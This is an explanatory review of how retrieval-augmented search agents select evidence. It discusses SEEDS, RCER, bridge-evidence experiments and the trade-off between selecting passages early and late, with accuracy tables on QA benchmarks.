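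On six sets of Wikipedia questions, an agent using SEEDS with QwQ-32B, a 2025 reasoning model from Alibaba, got 41.6% exact matches and read 3.1 documents per question. An agent that always read the top three results got 37.5% and read 7.7 documents, and one that could choose how far down the list to read did about the same. The SEEDS agent did more than shorten the list, since 44% of the documents it opened would have been missed by reading the same number from the top. However, the baselines were weak, since the model got 35.4% without any search and 35.3% when it read the top ten results.

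Liu and colleagues also added SEEDS to Search-o1, a system that has the model work through each batch of retrieved documents before it continues reasoning. They tested this version with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with SEEDS. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions that the agents answered with live web search.

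| Questions | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Documents DeepSeek read |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 40.6 / 40.2 | 45.1 / 43.7 | 19.2 / 9.2 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 / 39.8 | 44.2 / 45.2 | 26.2 / 12.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.2 / 33.6 | 57.2 / 58.4 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| HLE | 10.3 / 13.8 | 45.1 / 45.1 | 22.9 / 12.9 |

DeepSeek's accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points, while it read roughly half as many documents. QwQ's gains in this system were just as small on the three Wikipedia sets, so the DeepSeek result doesn't show that selection stops helping when the model gets stronger. Search-o1 already filters what it reads, so SEEDS had less to add. Liu and colleagues didn't run the simpler agent with DeepSeek, so it's unclear whether that agent's four-point gain depends on a weaker model.

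They also tested SEEDS with more distractors, replacing up to 80% of the results that lacked the answer with lower-ranked passages on the same topic. SEEDS opened fewer than 8% of the added passages, and its score rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.9%. The agent that read all ten results also improved, from 35.3% to 36.9%. The added passages were probably less misleading than the ones they replaced, since irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking tend to distract readers most.

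Reranking also helps agents, even when the reranker scores each passage separately. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) added the reranker monoT5 to keyword search, which raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from about 57% to 69% and cut its searches by 11%. MonoT5 rescored the top 50 results one at a time. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) found that moderate reranking on BrowseComp-Plus often helped more than extra reasoning during the search. Near-duplicate passages in a result list probably harm an agent less than a system that retrieves only once, because the agent can write a new query for the missing fact.

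### Five passages from a fixed pool

RCER, Zheng and colleagues' system, selects evidence only once, after the search ends. It retrieves four passages for the original question, then up to four more batches of two, for a maximum of 12. For each new batch, the model writes a query based on everything found so far. It then chooses five passages and writes notes on how they fit together, and the reader receives both. Qwen3.8-27B does all the steps.

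To isolate the selection step, Zheng and colleagues kept the pool fixed and changed how they chose the five passages. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, in percent.

| What the reader received | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five passages found | 79.9 | 72.5 | 55.2 |
| Five passages chosen together | 80.2 | 73.7 | 62.3 |
| Five passages chosen together, with notes | 81.5 | 82.2 | 66.5 |

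Choosing the passages together added 7.1 points on MuSiQue and very little elsewhere. The baseline was weak because it kept the first five passages, four of which came from the original question, and discarded nearly everything the later queries found. The test shows that it matters which five passages the reader gets, but it can't show whether five are better than 12, because Zheng and colleagues didn't give the reader all 12.

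On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the notes helped much more than the selection. The five selected passages already included all the labeled evidence for 983 of the 1,000 questions, and the notes still raised the score by 8.5 points. Most of that gain must have come from help in connecting the facts, not from finding or selecting them. The notes can also include information from the seven passages that the selector rejected, so the reader may have had evidence from more than five passages.

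### Losing the one passage that matters

A selector that removes distractors will sometimes remove evidence too. If a question needs four passages and the selector keeps each with 95% probability, independently of the others, all four survive only 81% of the time. Selection is therefore most likely to drop needed evidence on questions that require the most passages, which are also the questions where a good set helps most.

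How much of this risk is acceptable depends on the reader. In Yeh and Li's experiment, models answered 61.7% of unfamiliar questions correctly with one relevant document, and 48.0% when three distractors came with it. Suppose a selector removes all the distractors but loses the relevant document with probability q, and the reader can't answer without it. Then:

- accuracy with selection = 61.7 × (1 − q)
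- selection breaks even when q = 13.7 / 61.7, or about 22%

Even a selector that often dropped the relevant document would help that reader. But if a stronger reader scored 95% with the relevant document alone and 93% with distractors added, selection would help only if it dropped that document less than about 2% of the time. This is a good reason to expect selection to help less as readers improve, and possibly to hurt.

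Removing material that looks unimportant can also disconnect what remains. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) studies systems that retrieve from a graph, where facts are points joined by links. Keeping only the points that a model rated most important split the graph into separate pieces. In a query about a protein called MAPK1, the discarded points included the drug classes that connect medications to their target proteins. The low ratings were correct in that none of these points was an answer, but they were needed to show how the remaining points were related. On questions that needed several steps, this kind of pruning reduced the share of first answers that were correct by 28%.

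### Passages that lead to the next search

A passage can also be useful because it shows the agent what to search for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention her party. That passage alone couldn't answer the question, but the agent needed her name for its next query, which found the party. A selector that judged the first passage by whether it helps answer the question would have discarded it.

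To measure how common this is, the researchers ran an agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, read ten passages per search and could search up to four times. For each passage it read, they deleted that passage and replayed the rest of the run. They compared the replay with the original on three measures:

- how well the final answer matched the reference
- how highly the next search ranked the gold passages
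- how many turns the agent took

They put the three differences on a common scale and added them. They then compared the sum with a conventional measure of usefulness, which was whether a reader with no other evidence answered better with the passage than without it.

Across 23,322 deletions, the two measures were essentially uncorrelated (−0.026). In 35.7% of cases, the passage did not help the isolated reader, but removing it made the run worse overall. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these passages bridge evidence.

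The researchers explain that the 35.7% is much less informative than it seems. Only 3.3% of passages helped the isolated reader, since one passage can rarely answer a two-step question, while removing a passage made the run worse in 36.9% of cases. If the two measures were independent, 35.6% of passages would still fall into the bridge category. When the researchers used search scores instead of the isolated reader, they found 27.2%, but the same calculation predicts 27.1%.

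The lack of correlation may also be partly noise. Deleting any passage changes the prompt, and a small model can then take a different path for reasons unrelated to what the passage contained. On average, the final answers were slightly better after a deletion. A useful control, which the experiment doesn't include, would be to make equally small but meaningless changes to the prompt and count how often the run got worse.

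Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found some evidence for the mechanism. Names that were more common in relevant passages than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. But this doesn't show that the names came from bridge passages, and names in bridge passages appeared in the next query less often (3.2%) than names in passages classed as useless (4.5%). The Lingle example shows that the problem occurs, but the experiment doesn't establish how often, and the researchers tested only one small model.

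### Searching broadly and selecting late

Both objections apply mainly to selection during the search. Once the agent has found Lingle's party, the passage that names her as governor becomes useful, because the answer needs both facts. A selector that processes the whole pool at the end can take this into account, unlike one that judges each passage as it arrives. A final selector could also safely drop a page that only suggested a useful search term, because the agent has already used that term.

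Zheng and colleagues tested a version of RCER in which the model wrote each new query from only the newest passages, although the final selector still saw the whole pool. On MuSiQue, this lowered scores by 1.0 point on two-step questions, 1.7 on three-step questions and 6.2 on four-step questions. These results support keeping all retrieved passages available until the search ends, especially for questions with more steps.

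Keeping everything in the prompt can also use up the available space, as it did in some runs on BrowseComp-Plus. Some newer agents store the evidence elsewhere. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) describes an agent that saves chosen pages to a folder for each question and extracts passages from them once it has identified the fact it needs. It can return to the same page if its hypothesis changes. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) gives the agent a lasting store of search results and lets it write short programs to combine and filter them. The researchers built it partly because they found that search tools sometimes retrieve supporting passages without showing them to the agent.

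SEEDS is a compromise between early and late selection. The previews of all ten results stay in the prompt even if the agent opens only two. The agent can therefore still use a name from an unopened result in its next query, but only if the name appears in the preview. In the earlier experiments with a misleading hint, agents also often left the decisive page unopened even when they could see it in the list.

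Late selection still depends on search quality. When Zheng and colleagues replaced RCER's repeated searches with a single search for 12 passages but kept the final selection and notes, the score fell by 16.0 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.8 points on MuSiQue.
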